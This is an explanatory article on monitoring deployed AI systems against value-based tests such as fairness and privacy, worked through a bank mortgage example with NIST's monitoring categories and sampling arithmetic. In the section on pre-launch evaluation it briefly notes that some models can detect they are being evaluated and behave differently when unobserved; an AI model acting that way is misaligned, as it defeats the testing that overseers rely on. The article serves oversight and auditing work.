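# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI systems against pre-specified value-based tests

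## What it means to monitor a deployed system against value-based tests

Runtime monitoring of an AI system means checking its behaviour while people are using it. An organisation that monitors against value-based tests first decides what a value such as fairness or privacy requires of the system in a particular setting. It writes those requirements as tests on the system's inputs and outputs, then runs a program that applies the tests to the live system. If a test fails, the organisation may block a single output, call in a member of staff, or take the whole system offline for repair.

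The practice draws on two older traditions. One is runtime verification, a branch of computer science that *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes as checking an execution against a specification. The other is value-sensitive design, in which designers start from a moral value, work out whom a technology will help or harm, and derive design requirements from that. Runtime verification offers exact ways to decide whether a program has followed a rule, but the rule itself has to come from elsewhere, and value-sensitive design is a way to derive it.

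### From a value to a response

A bank's mortgage system illustrates the steps. The system reads an application and decides whether the bank should lend. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to present the Glass Box approach, an early explicit statement of the idea of monitoring a deployed system against value-based tests.

Each test starts from a *value*, an abstract good that people expect the system to respect, such as privacy. Privacy is too vague for a programmer to check, because the bank needs some personal information but customers do not owe it everything. A *norm* states what respecting the value requires in a given *context*, meaning the task, place, users, law and period in question. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest, as a possible compromise, a norm that obliges customers to give the bank whatever they also give their country's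 tax agency, and nothing more. A *requirement* is a norm made concrete enough to check on inputs and outputs, in this case that only data of that kind may enter the system. A *value-based test* adds a measure, a limit and a stated context, all of which the organisation fixes before it sees any results. The bank could count the items in each application that the national tax return does not contain, and set the limit at zero for private customers under the current year's tax rules.

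The *monitor* is the program that reads the running system's inputs and outputs and reports whether the system meets the tests. It relies on a *labelling function*, which turns those raw inputs and outputs into the facts a test refers to. This is easy when the input is a form with named fields. It is harder when a couple mentions in a covering letter that they are expecting a child and plan to switch to part-time work, because the labelling function has to recognise that sentence as information the tax agency does not hold. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) lists classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and language models among the possible labelling functions. Labelling errors carry through to the monitor's results, and the paper's proof that its monitor's answers are sound assumes a perfect labelling function.

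After each new input and output the monitor returns a *verdict*, such as satisfied, violated or undecided. Monitors need the third answer because some rules never come due at a fixed moment. If a company must eventually pay every valid invoice, an unpaid invoice is not yet a violation, however old it is, and it is not compliance either. Alamdari and colleagues put the matter formally. Let *I* be the set of possible inputs, *O* the set of possible outputs and *V* the set of verdicts. An assessment property is a function

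*f* : (*I* × *O*)⁺ → *V*

where (*I* × *O*)⁺ stands for all non-empty finite sequences of input-output pairs. A monitor is a program that computes *f*. The verdict can therefore depend on the whole history so far, which allows a monitor to catch a fault that no single decision shows. It cannot depend on anything outside that history, such as the system's source code or the reasons behind a decision.

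A verdict has an effect only through the *response*, which is the action the organisation has arranged to follow it. The response may be a log entry, an alert, a blocked output or, in the most severe case, suspension of the system until it meets stated conditions for its return.

The people who write the tests make the value judgements, and the monitor only checks output against those tests. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, defines a monitoring system as one that flags output that departs from people's expectations, and calls monitoring "a technical operation devoid of assigning value". Onnes also distinguishes monitoring from anomaly detection, in which a program learns normal behaviour from past data and flags departures from it. For example, if a bank has turned down a certain group of customers for twenty years, an anomaly detector trained on its records would treat those refusals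 as normal and not flag them.

Fixing tests beforehand also has a practical purpose, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. COMPAS is a program used in US criminal justice to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the program's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the program satisfied a different definition of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending in every group. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) conclude from the dispute that analysts without a clear specification can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. If the criterion is not fixed in advance, anyone can choose it after seeing which one the system passes. Fixing it in advance puts the choice on record, though it does not prove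 that the criterion is the right one.

### The Glass Box approach

Aler Tubella and colleagues divide the work into two stages. In the interpretation stage, people translate values into norms and norms into requirements, and they record each link between a value and a norm in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, in a mortgage application, revealing only information the tax agency already has counts as respecting privacy from the customer's point of view. In the observation stage, someone checks the system's behaviour against the requirements and traces the result back through the norms to the values. The bank can then say under which interpretation, and in which context, its system respects privacy. Aler Tubella and colleagues allow the observation stage to be carried out by runtime monitoring, simulation or formal verification, which means mathematical proof about what a program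 can do.

The monitor uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need access to the system's internal workings. Some algorithms are hard to explain. Explaining others may be too expensive or reveal trade secrets, and disclosure can breach someone's privacy. Often the organisation has no access to the internals; Alamdari and colleagues have in mind companies with little AI expertise that build a product on another company's language model. The Glass Box paper compares AI systems with people and corporations, whose decisions are also often opaque and whom society holds to account through audits, contracts and monitoring. The same tests apply to a neural network and to a hand-written set of rules, so an organisation can compare the two, or replace one with the other, without writing new tests.

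Because of this restriction, a monitor of this kind cannot distinguish a system that reliably keeps to a norm from one that has not broken it yet. The paper is also inconsistent about how much a passed test proves. Its abstract says that if inputs and outputs stay within the box, "we can guarantee that the system adheres to the value", but the body more cautiously treats meeting the requirements as an approximation to respecting the value. The cautious version seems right, because a bank could keep to the tax-agency norm in every application and then sell the data, and no test on the mortgage system's inputs and outputs would detect the sale.

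Two of the paper's four authors later acknowledged other limits. In *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022) point out that experts have to redo the interpretation for every application and may reach different results. They also object that the approach covers only measurable requirements, whereas the effects of an AI system depend partly on the people and organisations around it. For instance, someone has to check manually whether a developer has documented a design choice.

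### Monitoring, evaluation, auditing and enforcement

A second norm from the mortgage example, which concerns fairness, helps distinguish monitoring from related practices. If the monthly payments would be less than 30% of the customer's expected income, the mortgage is affordable and the bank should grant it. The bank may also lend above that threshold. The test is passed if the bank refuses no mortgages below the threshold.

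Before launch, the bank evaluates the system by running it on several thousand old applications and counting such refusals. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons why a clean result is encouraging but not conclusive. Evaluations mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use. Generative models can answer the same input differently each time. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not. Onnes adds that a system may not fit its local context. For example, developers may train a treatment recommendation system on data from several hospitals, while the one hospital that adopts it has its own protocols.

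The system is now live and refuses a customer whose payments would take 24% of her income. A monitor reads the application and the refusal as they occur and immediately returns "violated".

Suppose the bank has no monitor, and an examiner finds the same refusal in the records the following January. That is an *audit*, which Alamdari and colleagues describe as a systematic, possibly independent, formal examination of a system's historical behaviour. An audit can use the same computation as a monitor. Their "log auditor" applies *f* to the first input-output pair, then to the first two, and so on to the end of the log, so anyone who has a monitor can build an auditor by replaying the records through it. But the audit comes months after the customer received her refusal letter, and as Ferrando notes, offline verdicts cannot prevent effects in the execution that the log records. Audits also depend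 on what the running system records, which is why *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls for logs that let auditors reconstruct what happened when a problem occurred.

Detecting the refusal, even within a second, does not stop it. *Enforcement* means changing or blocking the system's behaviour so that it meets the requirement. For example, the bank's software might hold the letter back and pass the application to a loan officer. To allow this, the operation must wait for the monitor's result before it proceeds. Ferrando distinguishes observation events, which report activity without delaying it, from decision events, which hold an operation while the monitors respond. A blocked refusal still belongs in the audit record because the system attempted it.

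The bank's engineers may have a dashboard showing that the system answers 99.9% of requests and predicts defaults as well as it did last year. Both figures are useful, but a wrongful refusal might not change either. Accuracy can even conflict with a value. Aler Tubella and colleagues imagine that the couple expecting a child will see their income fall to 75% of its present level. Knowing this would improve the bank's forecast, but the privacy norm excludes that information.

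### NIST's account of post-deployment monitoring

Rao and colleagues use the word "monitoring" much more broadly. Their report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, applies it to any type of measurement, potentially continuous, such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. "Post-deployment" is the period after a system has at least partly gone into operation. The report covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes such things as economic trends and the spread of AI models. On this definition, the bank's monitor and its dashboard both count as monitoring, and its January audit would seem to as well.

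The report collects the views of practitioners and researchers and does not test any methods. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. They held three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third, held with the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 participants. The staff revised the categories in response, two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers. The final set has six categories, and the table gives an example of each for the mortgage system.

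| Category | NIST's question | What the bank might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Accuracy of default predictions |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Uptime and response times |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether loan officers understand its recommendations |
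| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Applications written to manipulate the system |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Data beyond what the tax agency holds; refusals below the 30% line |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether refusals shut some groups out of home ownership |

None of the six categories is specific to values. Value-based tests fall mainly under compliance, which covers laws, regulations, standards, controls and guidelines, at least where the organisation has written its norm into one of these. Tests for harm across whole populations belong under large-scale impacts, and a test of transparency would come under human factors. Vadlamani and colleagues recast the six categories as kinds of audit and divide them in much the same way, with fairness and privacy requirements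 under compliance and discriminatory outcomes under large-scale impact. Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap.

Compliance made up one of the smaller shares of both the workshop statements and the literature. The difficulties people raised about compliance were mostly about what to monitor, while those about functionality were more about how to monitor it. This fits the idea that the hard part of a value-based test is deciding on the norm.

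The report finds that best practices, validated methodologies and common terminology are still "nascent". For example, workshop participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report lists the question as open. Vadlamani and colleagues use "auditing" for the continuous checking of live systems, which Alamdari and colleagues call "monitoring" in a paper that appeared within months of theirs.

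The literature review's finding on methods covers work only up to June 2025, so it excludes the experiments that Alamdari and colleagues and Ferrando have since reported. Later sources still describe the field as fragmented. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how developers validate AI agents, finds that most monitoring papers specify local safeguards and do not connect requirements, simulation and runtime evidence to material an auditor could use. In November 2026, a bulletin on NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence", still listed monitoring and evidence collection among future work.

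## Turning a value into tests

In the Glass Box approach, statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C" justify each step from an abstract value to something a program can check. A second kind of statement, "X is done for the sake of Y", gives the reason for a requirement.

### "Counts as" and "for the sake of"

Legislators often write rules in abstract language so that the rules cover many cases and stay stable for a long time, but a computer needs exact meanings. *From human regulations to regulated software agents' behavior* (Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a rule that personal data should stay out of an organ transplant database unless they are strictly relevant to transplant activities. The rule alone does not settle whether the database may hold a patient's age. Before a programmer can conclude that it may, someone has to decide that age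 counts as personal data in national transplant policy and that it is relevant.

The paper treats a decision of this kind as a statement that holds only within a context. The notation *C* : *X* ⊑ *Y* means that in context *C* every *X* is a *Y*. This helps with a problem that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described in 1958. A rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but people can argue about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. A park authority cannot settle every debatable case of "vehicle" in general, but it can decide that bicycles count as vehicles in its park. Similarly, the designers of a computer system need only an interpretation that is valid where the system operates, and Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues expect them to work it out with legal experts.

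Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, arranges values, norms and requirements in a values hierarchy, which designers can build from either end. They can start with a value and make it more specific, or they can work in the opposite direction, taking an existing requirement and asking what it is for the sake of. A bank that inherits an old mortgage system could ask this about every field on the application form. If nobody can name a purpose for the "marital status" field, the bank has a reason to remove it.

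The two relations differ in strength. "Counts as" means that fulfilling the norms is enough to be considered adherence to the value, and Aler Tubella and colleagues want norms comprehensive enough for this to hold. "For the sake of" means only that a norm is meant to serve the value. A bank may encrypt its application forms for the sake of privacy, but encryption does not count as respecting privacy if the bank asks for information it has no legitimate reason to collect. A monitor's verdicts therefore support a conclusion about a value only where someone has made the "counts as" claim.

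People must also agree on what the value means before they can specify it. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of informational privacy and applies them to a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after some time. If it means control, users must be able to choose who sees what and change their minds later. If it means contextual integrity, data may flow only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not an employer. The bank's tax-agency norm comes closest to secrecy, because it restricts what the bank learns. A bank that treated privacy as control would instead test whether the customer had agreed to the use of each item, and an application containing only tax data could fail that test.

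### The mortgage example in numbers

Aler Tubella and colleagues start from the general idea that fairness means distributing costs and benefits in a way all stakeholders can accept. They apply it to a bank's relationship with a customer, its treatment of different customers, and its conduct over time.

They pair the norm about payments below 30% of income with another norm between bank and customer, this one about the property. The bank should lend if the loan is less than 70% of the property's execution value, roughly what a forced sale would bring, because it could then sell the house and recover its money after costs. Someone has to decide whether the bank must lend when either condition holds or only when both do, and that choice is part of the bank's interpretation of fairness. Suppose a customer who earns $3,000 a month wants to borrow $180,000 on a house with an execution value of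 $300,000, and the monthly payments would be $1,290. The loan is 60% of the execution value, but the payments are 43% of her income, so refusing her is a violation if either condition is enough and permissible if both are required.

For fairness between customers, the paper suggests that people in the same five-year age bracket, with incomes no more than $100 a month apart, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Aler Tubella and colleagues warn that bias can enter through these criteria. If the bank compares expected income over the next ten years instead of the next year, it favours customers with permanent jobs, since temporary workers cannot guarantee an income that far ahead. Age brackets can also separate customers who are close in age. If the brackets are 30 to 34 and 35 to 39, a 34-year-old counts as similar to a 30-year-old but not to a 35-year-old.

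This norm can also conflict with the 30% norm. Suppose two customers of the same age want the same loan, with payments of $900 a month. One earns $3,050 a month, so the payments are 29.5% of her income and the bank must lend. The other earns $2,960, so the payments are 30.4% of her income and the 30% norm allows a refusal. But their incomes are $90 apart, so the similarity norm requires the same decision for both. If the bank therefore lends to the second customer, the same argument applies to a third who earns $2,870, and so on down the income scale. Any yes-or-no decision with a cut-off has this problem, so the bank needs to state which norm takes priority near the cut-off, or send those applications to a loan officer.

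Fairness over time means that the bank should not drastically change its policy from one day to the next without warning. The paper gives no figures for this, so to test it, the bank would have to specify how large a change is drastic and how much notice is enough. For example, it could run last month's applications through today's system and allow at most 2% of the decisions to change, unless it had announced a new policy at least 30 days earlier.

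Privacy limits what information the bank may use in applying all of these norms. For the couple expecting a child, payments that are 24% of their income now will be 32% once their income falls to 75% of its present level. The bank would have to lend based on the present figure but could refuse based on the future one. Under the privacy norm, it must use the present figure. Aler Tubella and colleagues add that customers who want to reveal less could look for a bank that asks for less information and, because its risk is higher, lends more cautiously.

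### Which norms a program can check

A norm can be clear and still be impractical to monitor. The Glass Box paper takes two conditions from earlier work on software agents. A norm is *verifiable* if a machine can check it, given the necessary time and resources. It is *computationally tractable* if the machine can do so at any moment, quickly and with few resources. These conditions apply to monitoring but not necessarily to design. For example, a bank can train a neural network on several years of decisions so that it tends to treat similar cases alike, but it is much harder to check that no decision ever deviates from similar ones by more than a set percentage.

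In *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum use the two conditions to sort checks into five levels and recommend a way to handle each level. The mortgage examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Level | Mortgage example | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can check it cheaply at any time | Are the payments below 30% of stated income? | Check whenever needed |
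| A machine can check it cheaply with extra records | Has the bank decided a similar application before? | Build the records, then check through them |
| A machine can check it, but slowly | Do all of this year's decisions agree with one another? | Check at quiet times, on a schedule or at random |
| Only people have the information to check it | Is the income on the form true? | Delegate it to them |
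| Nobody can observe it directly | Did a loan officer refuse because the customer is pregnant? | Look for observable signs |

Organisations can sometimes move a norm to a level that is easier to check by changing how people work. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues discuss a rule that police officers should hold no more sensitive information than an investigation needs. A computer can't easily tell what an officer needs. But if the system asks officers to state how each requested item contributes to a case, it can check some of those statements immediately and mark others for a person to read later.

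The timing of the evidence also matters. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) distinguishes requirements on conduct from requirements on outcomes. Conduct can be its own evidence, since the bank refuses or grants the loan by sending the letter. Outcomes may come late and have several causes. A norm that the bank should not lend people into poverty might express fairness better than the 30% line, but the bank would wait years for the evidence, and some borrowers would get into difficulty because of job loss or illness.

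Norms also differ in how many decisions are needed to test them. One application and one letter can show a breach of the 30% norm. Testing the similarity norm requires data about many applicants within a given period and region. So does testing whether a bank lends fairly to people from different social backgrounds. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical methods to monitor this.

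Aler Tubella and colleagues expected that comparing each decision with all earlier ones would be very inefficient. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, have since built monitors that do it. Their rule is that similar inputs must receive similar outputs. For inputs *x* and *x′* with outputs *z* and *z′*, it reads

*d*ₓ(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε ⟹ *d*_z(*z*, *z′*) ≤ δ

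where *d*ₓ and *d*_z measure how far apart two inputs or two outputs are, and the organisation chooses the limits ε and δ. In the mortgage case, two customers in the same age bracket would be similar if

max(|income difference| / 100, |loan difference| / 5,000) ≤ 1

and their outputs would be similar only if both got the loan or both were refused. The monitor stores every past decision. When a new one arrives, it searches for earlier customers who were similar but got a different answer, and it returns the list so that people can examine it.

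A simple search compares each new case with all the old ones, so each check takes more work as records accumulate. Gupta and colleagues reduce this work by indexing past cases. Their tool, Clemont, took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even on image classifiers with more than 350 million parameters and about 150,000 input features. They also ran monitors through a sequence of 10.5 million decisions. Models trained to be robust or fair had fewer violations, but every monitored model had some, except in a few of the fairness cases.

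Their results also show that a single pair of similar customers with different answers proves that the system does not treat all similar inputs alike, but a long run without such a pair does not prove that it does, because the two customers who would reveal a difference may not have applied yet. The test is worse for privacy than a comparison between groups, because the bank must keep every past decision rather than a few running statistics. It also depends on how well the form describes each customer. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) points out that inputs can represent individuals badly, so two customers with matching forms may be in quite different situations.

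### How tightly to set a limit

Aler Tubella and colleagues use interest rates to show how a limit can be too tight or too loose. One possible fairness norm caps the mortgage rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, and another at the central bank's rate plus two percentage points.

| Central bank rate | Cap at 1.5 times the rate | Cap at the rate plus 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 10% |
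| 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0% | 0% | 2% |

The multiplied cap may work well in ordinary times, but when the central bank's rate reaches zero, the bank must either charge no interest or violate the norm on every mortgage, even though it may be treating its customers no worse than before. The paper raises the concern that adding two points might be too loose to guarantee much fairness. The table shows that this depends on the central bank's rate, because adding two points gives a looser cap than multiplying when the rate is below 4% and a stricter one when it is above 4%. Under either cap, the bank can still charge similar customers different rates.

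The bank can deal with part of this problem when it writes the test. It could state that the multiplied cap applies only while the central bank's rate is between 2% and 8%, and that outside this range the monitor returns "undecided" and alerts a named person. The bank would then have no test of its interest rates until someone set a new limit, but it would know that the test had lapsed and would not receive thousands of meaningless violation reports.

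### A complete test

Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum proposed an early template for this kind of specification, with an example from organ allocation. The norm forbids assigning an organ to a recipient before checking that the two are compatible. In the template, whoever writes the norm also specifies a violation condition (someone has assigned the organ without the check), a way to detect it (an alarm when an assignment starts, followed by a search for the completed check), a sanction (informing the board) and repairs. The repairs are to stop the assignment, record the incident, wait for the compatibility check and then resume.

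A test of an AI system needs more than this, because the facts it uses are often estimates. The table gives a complete specification for the affordability norm. The 30% figure comes from the Glass Box paper, and the other details are illustrative.

| Item | Entry for the mortgage system |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness between bank and customer |
| Norm | The bank should grant a mortgage that the customer can afford |
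| Requirement | No refusal if monthly payments are below 30% of expected monthly income |
| Context | Complete applications from private customers for a first home, in one country, under this year's lending and tax rules |
| Measure | Number of refusals below the line, with expected income taken from the latest tax return |
| Limit | Zero |
| Time window | Each decision before the letter goes out; totals for each calendar quarter |
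| Tolerated error | Refusals between 29% and 31% are "undecided"; staff check 200 random applications a quarter, and the totals are valid only if the monitor misread income in at most four |
| Owner | The head of retail lending, who may change the test only between quarters |
| Planned response | Hold the letter; a loan officer decides within two working days; the owner investigates after three confirmed violations in a week |

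The limit, which is the number of wrongful refusals the bank will accept, is easy to confuse with the tolerated error, which is how far off the measurement may be. If the monitor overestimates a customer's income by 2%, it calculates a ratio of 29.6% instead of the true 30.2%, and without a margin it would report a false violation. The band from 29% to 31% covers income errors of about 3% in either direction. A wider band would produce fewer false alarms but leave more customers near the threshold without a clear result.

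The entry for the measure also contains a value judgement. "Expected income" could mean last year's income, next year's or an average over ten years, and the example of the couple expecting a child showed that the choice can reverse a verdict. Here the monitor uses the income on the tax return, which keeps the fairness test within the privacy norm. It will therefore overestimate the income of a customer who has just lost her job, and if the bank refuses her a loan she can no longer afford, it will wrongly report a violation. The loan officer who receives the held letter can correct this error.

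Specifying a time window and an owner protects the test from convenient changes. A bank that could choose the period afterwards could report only its best month, and if nobody in particular owned the test, an engineer under pressure might raise the limit to stop the alerts.

### What formal requirements leave out

Critics of this approach argue that formal requirements lose much of what people mean by fairness or privacy. Frank Dignum, who helped write the Glass Box paper, now also raises this problem. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) give the example of a rule that doctors must not share a patient's records with anyone else without consent. They grant that such rules are transparent and consistent, but argue that they may oversimplify values, because they often ignore how much a value matters to a particular person and how serious the consequences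 are. And since values depend on context, rule writers would have to specify an exhaustive set of conditions.

Sileno and Zurek explain part of the loss. They model compliance with a norm as binary, while conduct can promote a value to different degrees. Norms define a region of acceptable conduct, and values help to choose the best action within it. Suppose one bank refuses every applicant whose payments would exceed 31% of income, and another offers those applicants a smaller loan that they can afford. Both banks pass the affordability test, although most people would probably call the second one fairer. Norms can also exclude conduct that serves the value well, or fail to promote the value at all. Sileno and Zurek therefore treat assessing the norms as a separate task that must continue alongside compliance checks.

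*Beyond the Digital Judge* objects that automated compliance checks tend to neglect cases where breaking a rule is desirable. A system that does not account for the reasons for a breach will treat all breaches alike. For example, a loan officer might refuse an elderly customer a mortgage she can afford because he suspects that a relative is pressuring her into it. The monitor would report the same violation as if he had refused her out of prejudice.

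Writing in exceptions helps to some extent. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum describe a Dutch regulation on police registers that requires the system to record automated retrievals of data. A later article exempts retrievals that result from linking registers, if someone has written a report of the link. Programmers can merge the two articles into one rule with an extra condition. The merged rule is quick to check but hard to maintain, because nobody can see which part came from which article. For laws that change often, the paper recommends keeping the articles separate, marking one as an exception to the other, and having a program generate the merged rule. This works for exceptions that someone has foreseen. The elderly customer's case needs a person, which is a good reason to plan a review by a loan officer rather than an automatic reversal.

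The objection is correct that formal requirements lose something, and the binary verdict makes some loss unavoidable. It is weaker as an argument against having tests, because a loan officer who decides without written norms still applies some interpretation of fairness, one that customers can't see. With the hierarchy, a reviewer who finds an absurd violation can follow the links from the requirement back to the value and check whether the rule still serves its purpose, though the links are useful only if someone does this.

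### Whose interpretation counts

People may also disagree about what the tests should require. Tzeng and Dignum list six groups whose values a system might follow: its direct users, the people who decide to deploy it, the people its decisions affect, the majority of society, vulnerable groups and policymakers. Van de Poel separates four things stakeholders can disagree about. In the bank's case, they might dispute whether privacy is relevant to mortgages, whether it matters more than an accurate forecast, whether it means secrecy or control, and whether the tax agency's records are the right place to set the limit.

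Reasonable people can interpret the same value very differently. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives an example from uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single mothers understood fairness as a balance of give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who asked for help and never offered any. The developers later discussed the app with a community that supports older people, where this interpretation made no sense because the older members mostly ask for help and rarely volunteer. That community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the helpers.

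People who agree on a concept can still measure it differently. Osman and d'Inverno give two ways to test give and take. One compares a member's requests with the number of times she offered to help, and the other with the number of times someone chose her to help. A member who offers ten times and is never chosen does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised groups and future generations. People a bank has already refused, for example, are unlikely to take part in the negotiation. He also takes a more hopeful idea from the philosopher John Rawls, that people can agree on requirements while disagreeing to some extent about the values behind them. A bank might accept the 30% line because few borrowers below it default, and a tenants' association might accept it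 because it thinks people who can afford a home should be able to buy one.

When people cannot agree on what a value means, an organisation can still compare explicit interpretations by running tests for each on the same records. Aler Tubella and colleagues mention that Americans and Europeans understand fair use of data differently. Osman and d'Inverno note that a machine may need only the concrete properties at the bottom of the hierarchy. They keep the more abstract levels because these help people discuss what a value should mean and reconsider it when a new community arrives. A tenants' association can argue that the threshold should be 35% instead of 30%, which it could not do if the threshold existed only in the weights of a neural network. This assumes that the bank publishes its tests and that somebody has the power to make it change them, but writing a norm down does not ensure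 either.

If the bank passes the affordability test for a quarter, it has shown that its recorded decisions on the applications covered by the context respected fairness between bank and customer, as the bank interprets it, within the tolerated error. The same decisions might fail the similarity norm. The result also does not carry over to a new context, even if the norm is worded the same way. In a country whose tax agency records people's religion to collect a church tax, a norm that lets the bank see whatever the tax agency sees would allow it to use an applicant's religion, and the privacy test would still return "satisfied".

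## What the monitor can observe

The bank's affordability test needs only one application and one letter, but other tests of the same system need records from thousands of customers, facts that the application form leaves out, or events from years after the decision. If the monitor never receives that evidence, the only justified verdict is "undecided", even if the test is carefully written.

### What each kind of test needs

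| Subject of the test | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One output | No refusal below the 30% line | The application and the letter |
| A whole interaction | The bank's chat assistant obtains consent before it requests a document | The full conversation in order, with any actions in other software |
| Many decisions | Similar customers get the same answer | Every decision in the period |
| Groups | Approval rates for men and women differ by at most 10 percentage points | Every decision and each applicant's sex |
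| Later outcomes | Men and women who would repay are equally likely to get a loan | Decisions, sex, and repayment records years later |

*Towards Runtime Monitoring for Responsible Machine Learning using Model-driven Engineering* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that generates monitors from a short specification. One example checks every 24 hours whether a model that predicts people's incomes favours men by more than 0.1. The specification has to name the protected attribute (sex) and the privileged group (men), and the monitor is useless if nobody recorded people's sex. The prototype's privacy monitor needs the model's training data, because it simulates attacks that try to work out whether a particular person's record was in it. A bank that rents another company's model probably does not have the training data.

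Machine-learning researchers call true outcomes "labels" or "ground truth". These labels are unrelated to the labelling function. Naveed and colleagues note that true outcomes can arrive quickly, like clicks on a button, or slowly, like loan repayments. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

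The bank's choice of fairness measure determines whether it has to wait for labels, which record whether borrowers repaid. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) lists demographic parity, which compares approval rates between groups, among the measures that need no labels. Equal opportunity needs them because it compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer demographic parity that is unrelated to fairness. Participants in the NIST workshops identified this "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get, as a major challenge for monitoring.

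### Records that are split or missing

Suppose the bank builds its chat assistant on another company's language model. The bank's servers hold the customer's account and the final reply, the model provider may hold the unfiltered output, and a third company may run the document search. Rao and colleagues report that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and that logs are often scattered across different systems. When several AI agents work together, communication delays can make it impossible to record all their states at one moment. This is a serious problem for tests that check the order of events. If two companies' clocks differ by three seconds, the combined log may show the assistant requesting a document before the customer agreed, even if the customer agreed first.

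The model's developer, by contrast, does not know what the model is doing in the bank unless the bank monitors this and passes the information on. Some use appears in neither company's logs, because employees with an approved AI tool may still use personal accounts with an AI service for some queries.

Group membership is often missing for a good reason. A bank that leaves ethnicity off its form to protect privacy cannot compare approval rates by ethnicity. It could guess ethnicity from names and addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make their approval rates look more alike. For example, if two groups are equal in size and the bank misclassifies 20% of each, with the same error rate for approved and rejected applicants, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6, and the system passes a test that allows a gap of up to 8.

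### Outcomes known for only some people

A bank observes repayment only among the applicants it accepts, so it cannot learn whether those it refused would have repaid.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 600 | 600 |
| Loans repaid | 570 | 570 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 100 | 250 |
| Share of all who would repay that got a loan | 85% | 70% |

The bank's records contain only the first two rows, which are identical for men and women. The system passes a test of demographic parity, and its loans perform equally well in both groups, yet it has wrongly refused 150 more women than men. The monitor can't calculate the last row because any number of the 400 refused women, from none to all, might have repaid. It can establish only that the share lies between 59% and 100% for women, and the same range applies to men.

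In fraud detection, investigators check only the claims that the system flags, so they learn whom it wrongly flagged but not whom it wrongly cleared. Suppose a city's system flags 100 of 1,000 benefit claims in each of two districts, and investigators find that 40 of each 100 are incorrect. Suppose the system also missed 10 incorrect claims in the first district and 60 in the second. It then caught 80% of the incorrect claims in the first district and only 40% in the second, but the investigators' records would look the same for both.

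Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, because they are selected in the same way. The city could investigate 90 randomly chosen cleared claims in each district, and would on average find one incorrect claim in the first and six in the second. But this would subject people to an investigation when nothing about their claims was suspicious. The bank could lend to a random few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it would risk losing money and leaving some of them with debts they can't pay.

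Complaints are easier to collect, but they are also selective. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people will ignore automated requests for feedback, or that only unhappy users will answer them. Rao and colleagues also cite the concern that affected people may not know they can report a problem.

### How many cases to review

Reviewers can check only a sample of a busy system's output. Suppose the bank's limit is that the chat assistant may reveal another customer's information in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations. Reviewers read *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no violation. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

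(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If no violations are found, 300 conversations support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the violation rate, and about 30,000 support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Reading 30,000 conversations at three minutes each takes 1,500 hours. A single violation among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the bank would then need roughly 47,000 conversations in total, with no others in violation, to bring it back down to 1 in 10,000.

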